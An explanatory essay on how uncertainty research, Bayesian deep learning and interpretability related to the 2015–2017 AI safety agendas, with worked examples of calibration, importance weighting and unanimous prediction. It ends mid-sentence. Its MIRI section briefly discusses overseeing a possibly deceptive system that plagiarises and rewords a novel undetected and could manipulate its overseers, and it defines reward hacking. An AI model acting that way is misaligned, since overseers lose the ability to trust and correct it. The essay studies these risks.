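# How Bayesian deep learning and mechanistic interpretability separated from the early AI safety agendas

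## Distributional shift, calibration and interpretability explained

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing serious unintended harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) was an early and widely read statement of the field's technical problems. Its five problems included robustness to distributional shift, which means getting a system to behave sensibly, and to signal uncertainty, on data unlike its training data. Understanding what happens inside a model was not one of the five, but the paper lists it near the end as a related topic, under the name "transparency".

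By 2021 the emphasis had changed. *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, from Open Philanthropy (a large safety funder since renamed Coefficient Giving), made interpretability one of its four research directions but had no direction for uncertainty. Owain Evans's guide to the direction on truthful AI did list training models to express uncertainty as one technique among several. Explaining this change requires following three research communities (Bayesian deep learning, benchmark-driven uncertainty research and mechanistic interpretability), after defining some technical terms.

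### Distributional shift

Distributional shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. For example, developers might train a speech recogniser on clean recordings, and a customer might then use it beside a busy road. Amodei and colleagues wrote that such a system performs very poorly on noisy speech and is often highly confident in its wrong answers, which some of them had seen in their own recognisers. They called the training distribution $p_0$ and the distribution in use $p^*$. They wanted the model to often perform well on $p^*$, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. Uncertainty research is mostly about detecting bad performance.

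Road noise changes the sound of speech but not the words, so a correct transcription still exists. Researchers call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the relation between input and correct label does not. In other cases, none of the model's possible answers is correct. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that can only tell cats from dogs and receives a picture of an airplane. An input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD), but usage varies. Snoek and Nado (2020), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, reserve the term for cases like the airplane, while Li and colleagues also apply it to covariate shift.

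### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier attaches a confidence to each answer, a number between 0 and 1. Calibration is agreement between that confidence and accuracy: answers given 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. In the notation of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, perfect calibration means

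$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

No finite test set can check this at every value of $p$, so researchers use an approximation, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin weight in proportion to its size:

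$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 75 right, then makes 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the first bin and 0 in the second. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the calibration error is $0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.075$. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

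The error in an individual bin can be much larger than the single figure. Here the worse bin is off by twice the average. Gaps can also cancel inside a bin. If the model had got 90 of its first 100 right, that bin would look perfect, even if the model was right on all 50 clear images and only 40 of 50 blurred ones. A low score also doesn't make a model useful. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a city where it rains on 30% of days, is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

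An ECE measures calibration only on the data used to compute it, which is the bigger limitation for safety. Snoek and Nado tested a popular correction, temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant fitted on held-out data. It improved calibration on the standard test set but often worsened it on shifted data.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge. It illustrates the difference with two questions: whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might put 50% on each answer in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the second question. More data can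 reduce only epistemic uncertainty, so the distinction matters when a system can wait, decline or gather information.

The usual way to put numbers on the two starts from a collection of plausible networks instead of a single one. Write $\theta$ for a network's weights and $q$ for a probability distribution over them. Then

$$\underbrace{H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{q}[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\bigr)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[H(p(y \mid x, \theta))\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; \theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

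where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is (one bit for a fair coin), and $I$ is mutual information, which here measures how much the networks disagree. Imagine two equally plausible networks and one photograph. If both give 50% cat and 50% dog, their average is 50–50 and the total is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 100% cat and the other 100% dog, the average is again 50–50 and the total is again one bit, but each network on its own is certain. All of the uncertainty is now epistemic.

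Some researchers dispute that reading of the second case. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, discuss a learner left with two candidate models that make opposite predictions. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between the models say it is at its maximum here. Those who define it by how many models remain plausible say it is close to zero, because the data have ruled out all but two.

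"Reducible" is also hard to define. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two overlapping classes that become separable when a second feature is measured, which removes noise that had seemed irreducible. Conversely, *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty that counts as epistemic under the formula above remains after any amount of data from the distribution in use, though a single observation obtained in a different way removes it. The split is therefore best treated as relative to a chosen model and a chosen way of collecting data, and it is still useful within those limits.

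### Why softmax confidence fails on unfamiliar inputs

Most classifiers produce their confidence with a function called softmax. The network computes a raw score, or logit, $f_k$ for each class $k$, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}.$$

On familiar inputs, training pushes a classifier's output probabilities towards the real frequencies of the classes, so they roughly estimate aleatoric uncertainty. They cannot isolate epistemic uncertainty, because a single network gives only one prediction, with no others to compare it against. An output of 50–50 looks the same whether the photograph is ambiguous or the network has seen too few like it. On unfamiliar inputs, the probabilities cannot be read as aleatoric uncertainty either, because no training example has constrained them there.

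Confidence often doesn't drop on strange inputs, so it is unreliable even as a crude alarm. The cat-and-dog classifier's probabilities for "cat" and "dog" must sum to one, which leaves nothing for "neither". If the airplane happens to share the features that separate dogs from cats, the classifier labels it "dog" with high confidence. Li and colleagues explain that softmax measures uncertainty about which known label fits, not about whether the input belongs to the training distribution.

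A theorem explains part of this. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If an input is multiplied by an ever larger factor, it eventually stays in one region, where each logit changes at its own constant rate. The largest logit's lead over the rest then grows without limit, and its softmax probability approaches 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in almost every direction under very mild conditions. Temperature scaling cannot prevent it, because the gap still grows without limit after being divided by a constant. As Hein and colleagues point out, the theorem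 does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum.

Softmax also discards the overall size of the logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares two small photographs, one that a trained network classified correctly and one for which it ranked the true label 27th. The softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.998, while an "energy" score computed from the logits gave 32.49 and 14.08, which are much easier to tell apart. This is an improvement but probably not a full solution. Li and colleagues tested several logit-based methods, including the energy score, on 14 image models. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, these methods on average also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

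Much of the case for Bayesian methods rests on keeping many plausible networks, whose disagreement can reveal unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues doubt that this is enough. As familiar data accumulate, the plausible networks converge, and their disagreement about unfamiliar inputs, such as airplanes, can fade along with their disagreement about familiar ones, such as dogs. In a small three-class experiment with a Bayesian final layer, detection got worse as the training set grew. The argument is clearest in the limit of infinite data. In practice, some weights may remain unconstrained no matter how many familiar inputs are added, and networks that differ in those weights can still disagree about unfamiliar inputs.

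### Interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, why a model produces its outputs. Some methods explain one output at a time. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the pixels of an X-ray that most affected a diagnosis, but does not show how the network used them.

Reverse engineering is more ambitious. It aims to recover the procedure that the network's weights carry out, much as a programmer might work back from a compiled program to readable source code. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, illustrate this with a language model that receives the sequence ABABA and predicts B. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, find an earlier A, and others working with them pick out whatever came after it. This account also covers other repeated sequences, and researchers can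 test it by disabling the heads and checking whether the prediction changes. However, it doesn't explain how the model detects the repeating pattern or how it turns the retrieved B into an output.

When the speech recogniser makes confident mistakes, an uncertainty researcher wants it to be less confident, while a researcher doing this kind of interpretability wants to find the computation that produced the mistakes.

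### The three research communities

Researchers in Bayesian deep learning ask which settings of a network's weights are plausible given the data, and what those settings jointly predict. In principle the answer is an average over all possible weights,

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta,$$

where $D$ is the training data and $p(\theta \mid D)$, the posterior, is the probability of the weights given that data. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so a result is typically a closer or cheaper approximation to the posterior, a better prior (the distribution over weights assumed before any data arrive), or an account of why an existing method works. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, give a fair picture of the contents: choices of prior, several families of approximate inference, and arguments over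 how to judge the outcome. A typical paper derives a method from probability theory and then tests it on standard datasets.

Benchmark-driven uncertainty research ranks methods by their scores on shared tests, whether or not they have a Bayesian derivation. A typical paper compares a set of methods across a set of datasets. Snoek and Nado, for example, applied 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities to a test set of photographs and tracked how each method's accuracy and ECE changed. Deep ensembles, which average several networks trained from different random starts, performed best overall as the corruption grew more severe. For detecting OOD inputs, the usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Many people work in both this community and the Bayesian one, and ensembles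 can belong to either, depending on whether one sees them as an approximate posterior or simply as a method that works.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers ask what algorithm a trained network has learned. Their results are features (directions or units in the network's activations that stand for something recognisable) or circuits (sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation), ideally with evidence from interventions. A typical paper proposes a circuit for one narrow behaviour in one model and measures how closely that circuit alone reproduces the full model's performance. Researchers also use the name more loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that some authors reserve "mechanistic" for causal explanations, while others use it for any inspection of a model's internals. It can also mean work by people from a particular community with ties to AI alignment,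 the problem of getting capable AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. Researchers in computational linguistics do much of the same work, and not all of them use the label.

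## What the safety agendas of 2015 and 2016 asked for

Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, chose problems that machine learning researchers could start experimenting on straight away. Chris Olah, one of the group, announced their paper in June 2016 in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He wrote that most earlier discussion of safety risks had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that researchers should ground their concerns in real machine learning work.

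### Distributional shift as a source of silent failure

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where things went wrong. Sometimes the designer specifies the wrong objective, and sometimes the objective is right but impractical to check often. Distributional shift belongs to a third group, in which the objective is correct but the system has learned something false from too little or badly chosen data. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot, which might have learned in factories to use harsh chemicals that would ruin an office, or might try to wash a pet with soap the first time it meets one.

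The main worry was that such failures can be silent. If a medical classifier gives a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, nobody sends the case to a doctor for review. An agent running a power grid might wrongly but confidently conclude that a region is short of power, and overload it. Safety checks that depend on trained models, such as a vision system that decides whether a route is clear, can also fail silently.

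They therefore wanted models to detect their own failures, ideally with statistical assurances about how often these would happen. They assumed that developers have plenty of labelled data from the training distribution $p_0$ but little or none from $p^*$, the distribution in use, and so can't simply measure the model's accuracy in use. They also described the problem in terms of software engineering, where a component comes with a contract stating when it will work. Most machine learning systems, they wrote, have an implicit contract that guarantees good performance only if the training and test distributions are identical. That condition is hard to check and rarely true.

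### Importance weighting

One way to estimate performance on $p^*$ is to reweight the training data. It requires the covariate shift assumption, which in this notation is $p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x)$. Write $\ell(x, y)$ for the model's loss on an example, for instance 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\ell(x,y)] = \sum_{x,y} p^*(x)\,p_0(y \mid x)\,\ell(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}\,\ell(x,y)\right].$$

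So a developer can estimate the loss in use by weighting the loss on each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$ and averaging the results. The developer can also use these weights to retrain the model for the new setting.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled street photographs, of which 1% show night scenes, and half of the photographs in use will be taken at night. Suppose also that night photographs look alike in both settings, as do day photographs. Each of the 10 night photographs then gets a weight of $0.50/0.01 = 50$, and each of the 990 day photographs gets $0.50/0.99 \approx 0.505$. Night and day now count equally, as they should, but half of the estimate rests on ten photographs. A common measure of the damage is the effective sample size:

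$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{10 \times 50^2 + 990 \times 0.505^2} \approx 40.$$

The estimate is roughly as noisy as one from 40 photographs drawn from the new setting. One extra mistake on a night photograph raises the estimated error rate by five percentage points.

If the training distribution contains no night photographs, the weight for night is $0.50/0$, which is infinite. The developer has no night photographs to apply it to, so a weighted average over the available photographs measures only daytime performance. Amodei and colleagues point out more generally that the variance of these estimates is very large or even infinite unless $p_0$ and $p^*$ are close. Importance weighting therefore helps least when the shift is large. It also requires good models of both input distributions, which are much harder to get for photographs in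 general than for a single day-or-night variable.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also objected that nobody can test the covariate shift assumption without labels from the new setting. If the assumption is false, the estimate can be wrong with no warning. The paper suggested assuming that something else stays fixed. For example, suppose 80% of people with flu have a cough and 10% of people without flu do. When 1% of a clinic's patients have flu, a patient with a cough has about a 7% chance of having it. In an epidemic where 20% have flu, the chance is 67%. The chance of flu given a cough has changed, so the covariate shift assumption fails, but the clinic can still assume that flu causes coughs at the usual rate.

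The clinic can partly test this assumption. It implies that between 10% and 80% of patients will have a cough, so the clinic should reject it if only 5% do. If the assumption holds, the clinic can work out how common flu has become from the share of patients coughing, without diagnosing anyone. But this approach needs a model of how labels produce inputs, and it can perform very badly when that model is wrong.

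### Other ways to predict performance

A model family is well specified if it contains the true relation between inputs and labels. A single model is then best under both $p_0$ and $p^*$, and the only remaining problem is estimating it from a finite sample. Amodei and colleagues doubted that real model families are often well specified. Very flexible ones, such as large neural networks, might come close. But with finite data, even a learner that could consider every computer program could only learn programs up to some length, and the true one might be longer.

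They were interested in applying the bootstrap to neural networks. The bootstrap estimates how much a fitted model would vary by refitting it on resampled data. They cited recent work that applied it to a network's weights, and wanted to know whether it could also predict performance outside the training distribution. Networks trained this way closely resemble the deep ensembles that later did well on uncertainty benchmarks.

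A less demanding approach specifies only part of the model. In linear regression, for instance, one can assume

$$y = \langle w^*, x \rangle + v, \qquad \mathbb{E}[v \mid x] = 0,$$

where $w^*$ holds the true coefficients and $v$ is noise. The noise can have any shape, and its size can depend on $x$, as long as it averages to zero for every input. This is already enough to identify $w^*$, and the same coefficients minimise squared prediction error even if the distribution of $x$ changes. Economists have developed many tools of this kind. The authors found the approach promising but weren't sure it could move beyond simple situations or very cautious predictions.

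Unsupervised risk estimation, the version most relevant to uncertainty, models only the errors. A researcher has a trained model and unlabelled data from $p^*$, and tries to estimate the model's error rate. This could work even after an enormous shift, because the method only needs to detect that the error rate is high, not produce good predictions.

Disagreements between classifiers on unlabelled data are evidence of errors. If two classifiers disagree on 30% of night photographs, at least one is wrong each time, so their error rates must add up to at least 30%. They may also make the same mistake, which disagreement can't reveal. Researchers therefore add an assumption, such as that certain errors are independent once the true label is known. Jacob Steinhardt, another coauthor of the paper, developed a method of this kind with Percy Liang. The independence assumption can fail dangerously.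 Classifiers trained only on daylight photographs may make the same mistakes at night, and their agreement would then make the estimated error rate too low.

Amodei and colleagues also considered training on many distributions, in the hope that a model that works on all of them will work on a new one. One of them had found that this helped in speech recognition. They still wanted developers to stress-test such a model on data substantially different from any of its training sets, and to give it a way to detect inputs that are too new.

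### Responding to a shift, and the speech experiment

Detecting an out-of-distribution failure is useful only if the system then responds sensibly. The natural response is to ask a person, but when the output is complicated, such as a long transcript, it may be unclear what to ask, and sometimes there isn't time. Control engineers had methods for finding cautious actions that keep a system within a safe region. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" said that, as far as its authors knew, nobody had combined these with methods for detecting out-of-distribution failures.

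Agents that can act in the world have more options. A robot could move closer to a speaker it cannot hear, try a potentially dangerous chemical in a controlled setting first, or practise listening to accented speech. Amodei and colleagues called this area mostly unexplored and suggested that popular training environments were too simple to need such behaviour.

The main experiment that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed was to train a state-of-the-art speech recogniser on a standard dataset and try to make it well calibrated on other test sets, such as noisy and accented speech. Its transcriptions of those test sets could be poor, as long as its confidence fell along with its accuracy and its performance on the original data didn't suffer. The paper added that a single method that could estimate its own performance on new data across speech, sentiment analysis and computer vision would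 inspire confidence.

This proposal is already close to a benchmark, with a fixed training set, several shifted test sets and a calibration score. Snoek and Nado's later tests on corrupted photographs have the same design. The proposal's weakness for safety is that researchers who know the test will involve noise and accents can tune their methods to those shifts. Success then gives much weaker evidence about how the methods would handle a shift that nobody thought of.

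### Bayesian methods and transparency in the paper

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) states no preference for Bayesian methods, though Bayesian researchers could reasonably offer them as a solution to the problems it describes. Its section on reward hacking (an agent scoring well in ways its designer did not intend) mentions that uncertainty over a network's weights may help against adversarial examples. Its section on safe exploration cites Gal and Ghahramani's Bayesian interpretation of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, as one way to estimate uncertainty. For distributional shift, it discusses importance weighting, econometrics and the bootstrap, none of which requires a Bayesian view.

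"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives transparency one line, "How can we understand what complicated ML systems are doing?", followed by four references. The line is part of a list of related problems that also includes privacy, fairness, security and policy. The word "transparency" appears in two other places, but there it refers to agents whose behaviour makes their goals or their work easy for an observer to judge. The short treatment probably reflects the paper's focus on accidents more than a low opinion of the topic, since the paper describes the related problems as having "both urgency and great promise".

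### What other agendas wanted

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) was one of several agendas from these years, and it drew on earlier ones. Amodei and colleagues credit informal writing by two of them, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, with inspiring parts of the paper. They also cite a broader document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which first circulated in 2015 as the basis for an open letter that gathered over 8,000 signatures.

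Russell and colleagues approached the problem through formal verification, which means proving that a system satisfies a specification, in the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions $\phi$, then the behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$". A system with a correct proof can still do harm if $\phi$ is false in the real world or $\psi$ is the wrong requirement. Under distributional shift, for example, $\phi$ is false because it assumes that the data in use resemble the training data. Russell and colleagues noted that the guarantees of statistical learning theory mostly depend on a similar assumption, and need impractically large samples even when it holds.

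For the long term, they wanted to know how a system's learned versions of human concepts would generalise "in radically new contexts", and said that little work had been done on this. They wanted a theory of when learning goes wrong more than they wanted a confidence score. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer companion written partly to guide grant applicants, suggested one Bayesian tool, Bayesian quadrature. It estimates an integral together with the uncertainty in the estimate, and might support stronger claims about how learning algorithms perform.

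Neither document has a programme for looking inside neural networks. Russell and colleagues use the word "transparency" only for public openness about autonomous weapons. The survey comes closer when it discusses whether programmers should write ethical rules by hand or have a system learn ethics from people. It warns that people may not be able to inspect learned ethics, and suggests examining an ethical system's content manually as one way to validate it.

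Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, put epistemic uncertainty into the definition of safety itself. In his account, safety means minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of outcomes severe enough to count as harmful. Risk here covers outcomes whose probabilities are known. Standard training minimises the average loss on the training sample,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i),$$

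and Varshney argued that this does not deal with epistemic uncertainty. A situation missing from the sample adds nothing to the sum, however much harm a mistake there would do, and harmful outcomes often occur in rare or unexpected conditions. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, added that where mistakes are harmless, minimising risk is enough. Presumably a film recommender can live with its ignorance, while a medical system needs either to reduce it or to guard against its effects.

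The agenda most favourable to Bayesian methods came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of very advanced AI. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) described a problem it called inductive ambiguity identification, and said the technical challenge was the same as in Amodei and colleagues' work on distributional shift. It illustrated the problem with an old parable about an army neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network learned to recognise brightness instead, because all the Soviet tanks in its training photographs stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud.

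The training data fit both rules equally well, and test photographs from the same two days would not have exposed the mistake. Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that could detect that it had seen no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask the user about them. They wrote that a Bayesian classifier might do this automatically if it had a variable for how much brightness matters and remained uncertain about its value. Choosing the right variables and tracking the probabilities is difficult in practice, so they asked for more realistic priors and better inference.

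They also looked at the KWIK ("knows what it knows") framework. A KWIK learner keeps every rule that fits the data so far, answers only when all the remaining rules agree, and otherwise asks a person. If it were shown an American tank in sunshine, the tank rule and the brightness rule would disagree, so it would ask. The person's answer eliminates at least one rule each time, so with $N$ candidate rules, one of them correct, the learner asks at most $N - 1$ times and never makes a mistake when it answers on its own. However, efficient versions existed only for simple sets of rules, and the guarantee depends on the correct rule being in the set. If it isn't, all the remaining rules can agree on a wrong answer.

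MIRI's standard was much stricter than calibration. Taylor and colleagues had in mind guarantees that, after some period, a system would make no significant mistakes. They rejected conformal prediction because a single error could do too much harm, and that method gives a set of possible labels that contains the true one only, say, 95% of the time. A calibrated speech recogniser would fail this standard too, since one in twenty of the answers it gave with 95% confidence would be wrong. Amodei and colleagues would have counted that recogniser as valuable progress. Their target was much easier to design experiments for, but MIRI's was closer to what a system capable of catastrophic mistakes would need.

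Taylor and colleagues also gave transparency a larger role, in a section on how a person can oversee a system that might be deceptive. They noted that some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. A system trained to write novels could plagiarise one and reword it, and even a more intelligent human judge might not notice. Tools that show a system's internal reasons would let the overseer evaluate more than the finished novel. They reviewed methods for visualising what networks represent, for approximating a decision with a simpler model, and for building models simple enough to read in full. They considered more transparent systems a good first step, but said existing work had not addressed systems capable of manipulating their overseers.

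### Later criticism

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compared three of the five problems with real failures and found that the technical descriptions left out important causes. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman crossing outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. The operator was looking at a phone. Managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did, and US accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal 2016 crash, a Tesla did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky, and the investigators cited the driver's overreliance on the automation. Raji and Dobbe concluded that safety research should pay more attention to engineering practice, to evidence from deployed systems and to the people those systems affect.

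They did not re-examine distributional shift, but some of their cases bear on it. The Tesla gave no collision warning and did not brake, the kind of silent failure that Amodei and colleagues feared. In another case, a Texas cancer centre had tried to use IBM's Watson for treatment advice. When regulators approved a new drug on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The right treatment for the same patient had changed, which breaks the covariate shift assumption, so reweighting old cases would not have corrected the recommendations.

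Amodei and colleagues set out to study only one class of problem, accidents. They listed fairness, privacy and policy separately, and they said that technical solutions to side effects would not replace extensive testing or careful thought by designers. But they defined an accident relative to what the designer intended, so their framework has less to offer people harmed by a system that works as intended, such as the Netflix subscribers who sued over the exposure of their viewing records in a contest to improve recommendations.

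The criticism also applies to the idea that an uncertain system should ask for human help. Uber had a human operator in the car and a way for managers to check on operators, but neither prevented the death. The Tesla driver could override the system but was not prepared to act once the danger was close. Better uncertainty estimates might have produced an earlier warning, but someone would still have had to be paying attention. Amodei and colleagues had noted part of this problem, that there may be no time to ask. Their alternative was a cautious policy that the system could carry out by itself, which in the Tesla's case would have meant braking without waiting for the driver.

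## Grants and workshops that brought the fields together, 2015 to 2017

Some of the problems in these agendas had funding before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Elon Musk then pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and FLI called for proposals. Nearly 300 applicants responded, and that summer FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 teams.

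### The 2015 grants programme

Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of that money. It said there were more good proposals than Musk's contribution could cover, and that it wanted to draw mainstream academics into a very young field. One of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei, joined the review panel. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), he argued for sending 11 proposals to the second round. Ten went through, and four of those won grants.

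Open Philanthropy also gave a short list of research directions that it found promising, "though with low confidence". The list included transparency, robustness to changes of context and calibration of uncertainty. Six years later, transparency was the only one of the three with its own direction in the funder's request for alignment proposals.

The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarises the winning projects, several of which concerned distribution shift or uncertainty. Brian Ziebart proposed to prevent overconfidence on unfamiliar questions by making predictions that hold up in the worst case consistent with past data, which makes a model less certain wherever the data leave the answer open. Fuxin Li planned to judge a deep network's confidence by how far a new image lies from the region where the network works well, so that a robot could avoid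 a dangerous manoeuvre when confidence was low. Stefano Ermon wanted to certify the accuracy of approximate probabilistic inference, because the standard approximations, which Bayesian deep learning also relies on, mostly came without guarantees.

Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of the main academic society for AI, wanted systems to cope with "unknown unknowns", things their designers had not anticipated. He wanted them to detect unexpected changes, rule out unsafe actions before trying to maximise anything, and ask people for help. Within a year, he and three colleagues published a theoretical paper on how much data anomaly detection needs.

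Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University proposed robots that could answer questions about their choices. Dietterich also worked on explanation, as his part in a 2016 colloquium shows.

None of the project summaries mentions Bayesian neural networks or proposes to reverse engineer a trained network. Open Philanthropy thought deep learning was under-represented and suspected that small budgets were part of the reason. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds.

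### Unanimous prediction

Percy Liang's grant supported two methods for handling large shifts. *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning* (Liang, Steinhardt and Khani, 2016) presented them as alternatives to the usual goal of low average error. A model that is wrong on 1% of inputs can still be dangerous, because adversaries may seek out those inputs and an agent maximising an objective may steer towards them.

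*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) describes a system designed to either answer correctly or output "don't know" on any input. Like the KWIK learner that interested MIRI, it answers only when every model that fits the training data agrees, so it is never wrong if the true model is among them. The paper made this rule fast enough for the practical task of translating questions into database queries.

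In the simplest version, each word contributes zero or more terms to the query. Suppose the training data are:

| Question | Query terms |
|---|---|
| cities in Iowa | city, IA |
| cities in Ohio | city, OH |
| area of Iowa | area, IA |

These examples determine what "Iowa" and "Ohio" mean, but not whether "cities" or "in" contributes the term *city*, or whether "area" or "of" contributes *area*, so four models fit. For the new question "area of Ohio", all four return *area, OH*, so the system answers. For "area in Ohio", they return four different queries. One model, for example, takes *area* from "of" and *city* from "in", so it returns *city, OH*. The system therefore outputs "don't know", although a person would have no trouble with the question.

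Linear algebra explains the difference. Write each training question as a row of word counts in a matrix $S$, the corresponding query terms as rows of a matrix $T$, and a model as a matrix $M$ with $SM = T$. If a new question $x$ is a weighted sum of training questions, $x = \alpha^\top S$, then

$$xM = \alpha^\top S M = \alpha^\top T$$

for every model that fits. "Area of Ohio" is "cities in Ohio" minus "cities in Iowa" plus "area of Iowa". No such sum gives "area in Ohio".

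Khani and colleagues proved that checking two models is enough, even when the set contains infinitely many. They take one from the interior of the set and draw the other at random from a small ball around it. If any models in the set disagree about a question, the probability that these two agree is zero. The pair resembles a small ensemble, but the guarantee does not extend to two separately trained neural networks.

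The guarantee holds no matter how far the new inputs are from the training data. An adversary who chooses the questions can only make the system say "don't know" more often. On GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about US geography, the system produced a full query for 59% of the test questions and made no mistakes. The best conventional system had precision and recall of 91.1%. Khani and colleagues suggested using their method to certify some of a conventional system's answers and sending the rest to people.

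The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the true model is in the set. This was false for GeoQuery, where "largest" means *longest* before "river" and *biggest* before "city". Khani and colleagues used pairs of words to capture some of this context and dropped training examples that still didn't fit. The perfect score on 280 test questions is therefore encouraging, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

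Large neural networks have the opposite problem. They are so flexible that, for almost any answer to a new question, some network fits all the training data and gives that answer, so unanimity would be very rare. A Bayesian average gives implausible networks little weight, so one of them can't block an answer, but it loses the guarantee.

### Estimating error without labels

The second method is a form of unsupervised risk estimation. In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) assumed that each input splits into three parts, or views, that are independent of each other once the true label is known.

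A simplified case shows why they needed three. Suppose three classifiers, each using its own view, answer a yes-or-no question, and classifier $i$ is right with probability $a_i$ whichever answer is true. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$g_{ij} = a_i a_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j), \quad \text{which gives} \quad 2g_{ij}-1 = (2a_i-1)(2a_j-1).$$

Two classifiers give one equation with two unknowns. A third classifier brings the total to three equations with three unknowns, and then

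$$(2a_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2g_{12}-1)(2g_{13}-1)}{2g_{23}-1}.$$

If the rates of agreement are $g_{12} = 74\%$, $g_{13} = 66\%$ and $g_{23} = 62\%$, the right-hand side is $0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$. So $2a_1 - 1 = 0.8$, and the first classifier is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the others.

The square root could also be $-0.8$, which would make the accuracies 10%, 20% and 30%. Unlabelled data cannot rule this out, because the inputs would look the same if "yes" and "no" had swapped meanings. Steinhardt and Liang therefore had to assume that the model's labels match the true ones better than any rearrangement of them would.

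Their full method handles $k$ classes and graded losses. Let $f_v(x_v, i)$ be the score that view $v$ gives to class $i$. Three-way averages of these scores, which need no labels, satisfy

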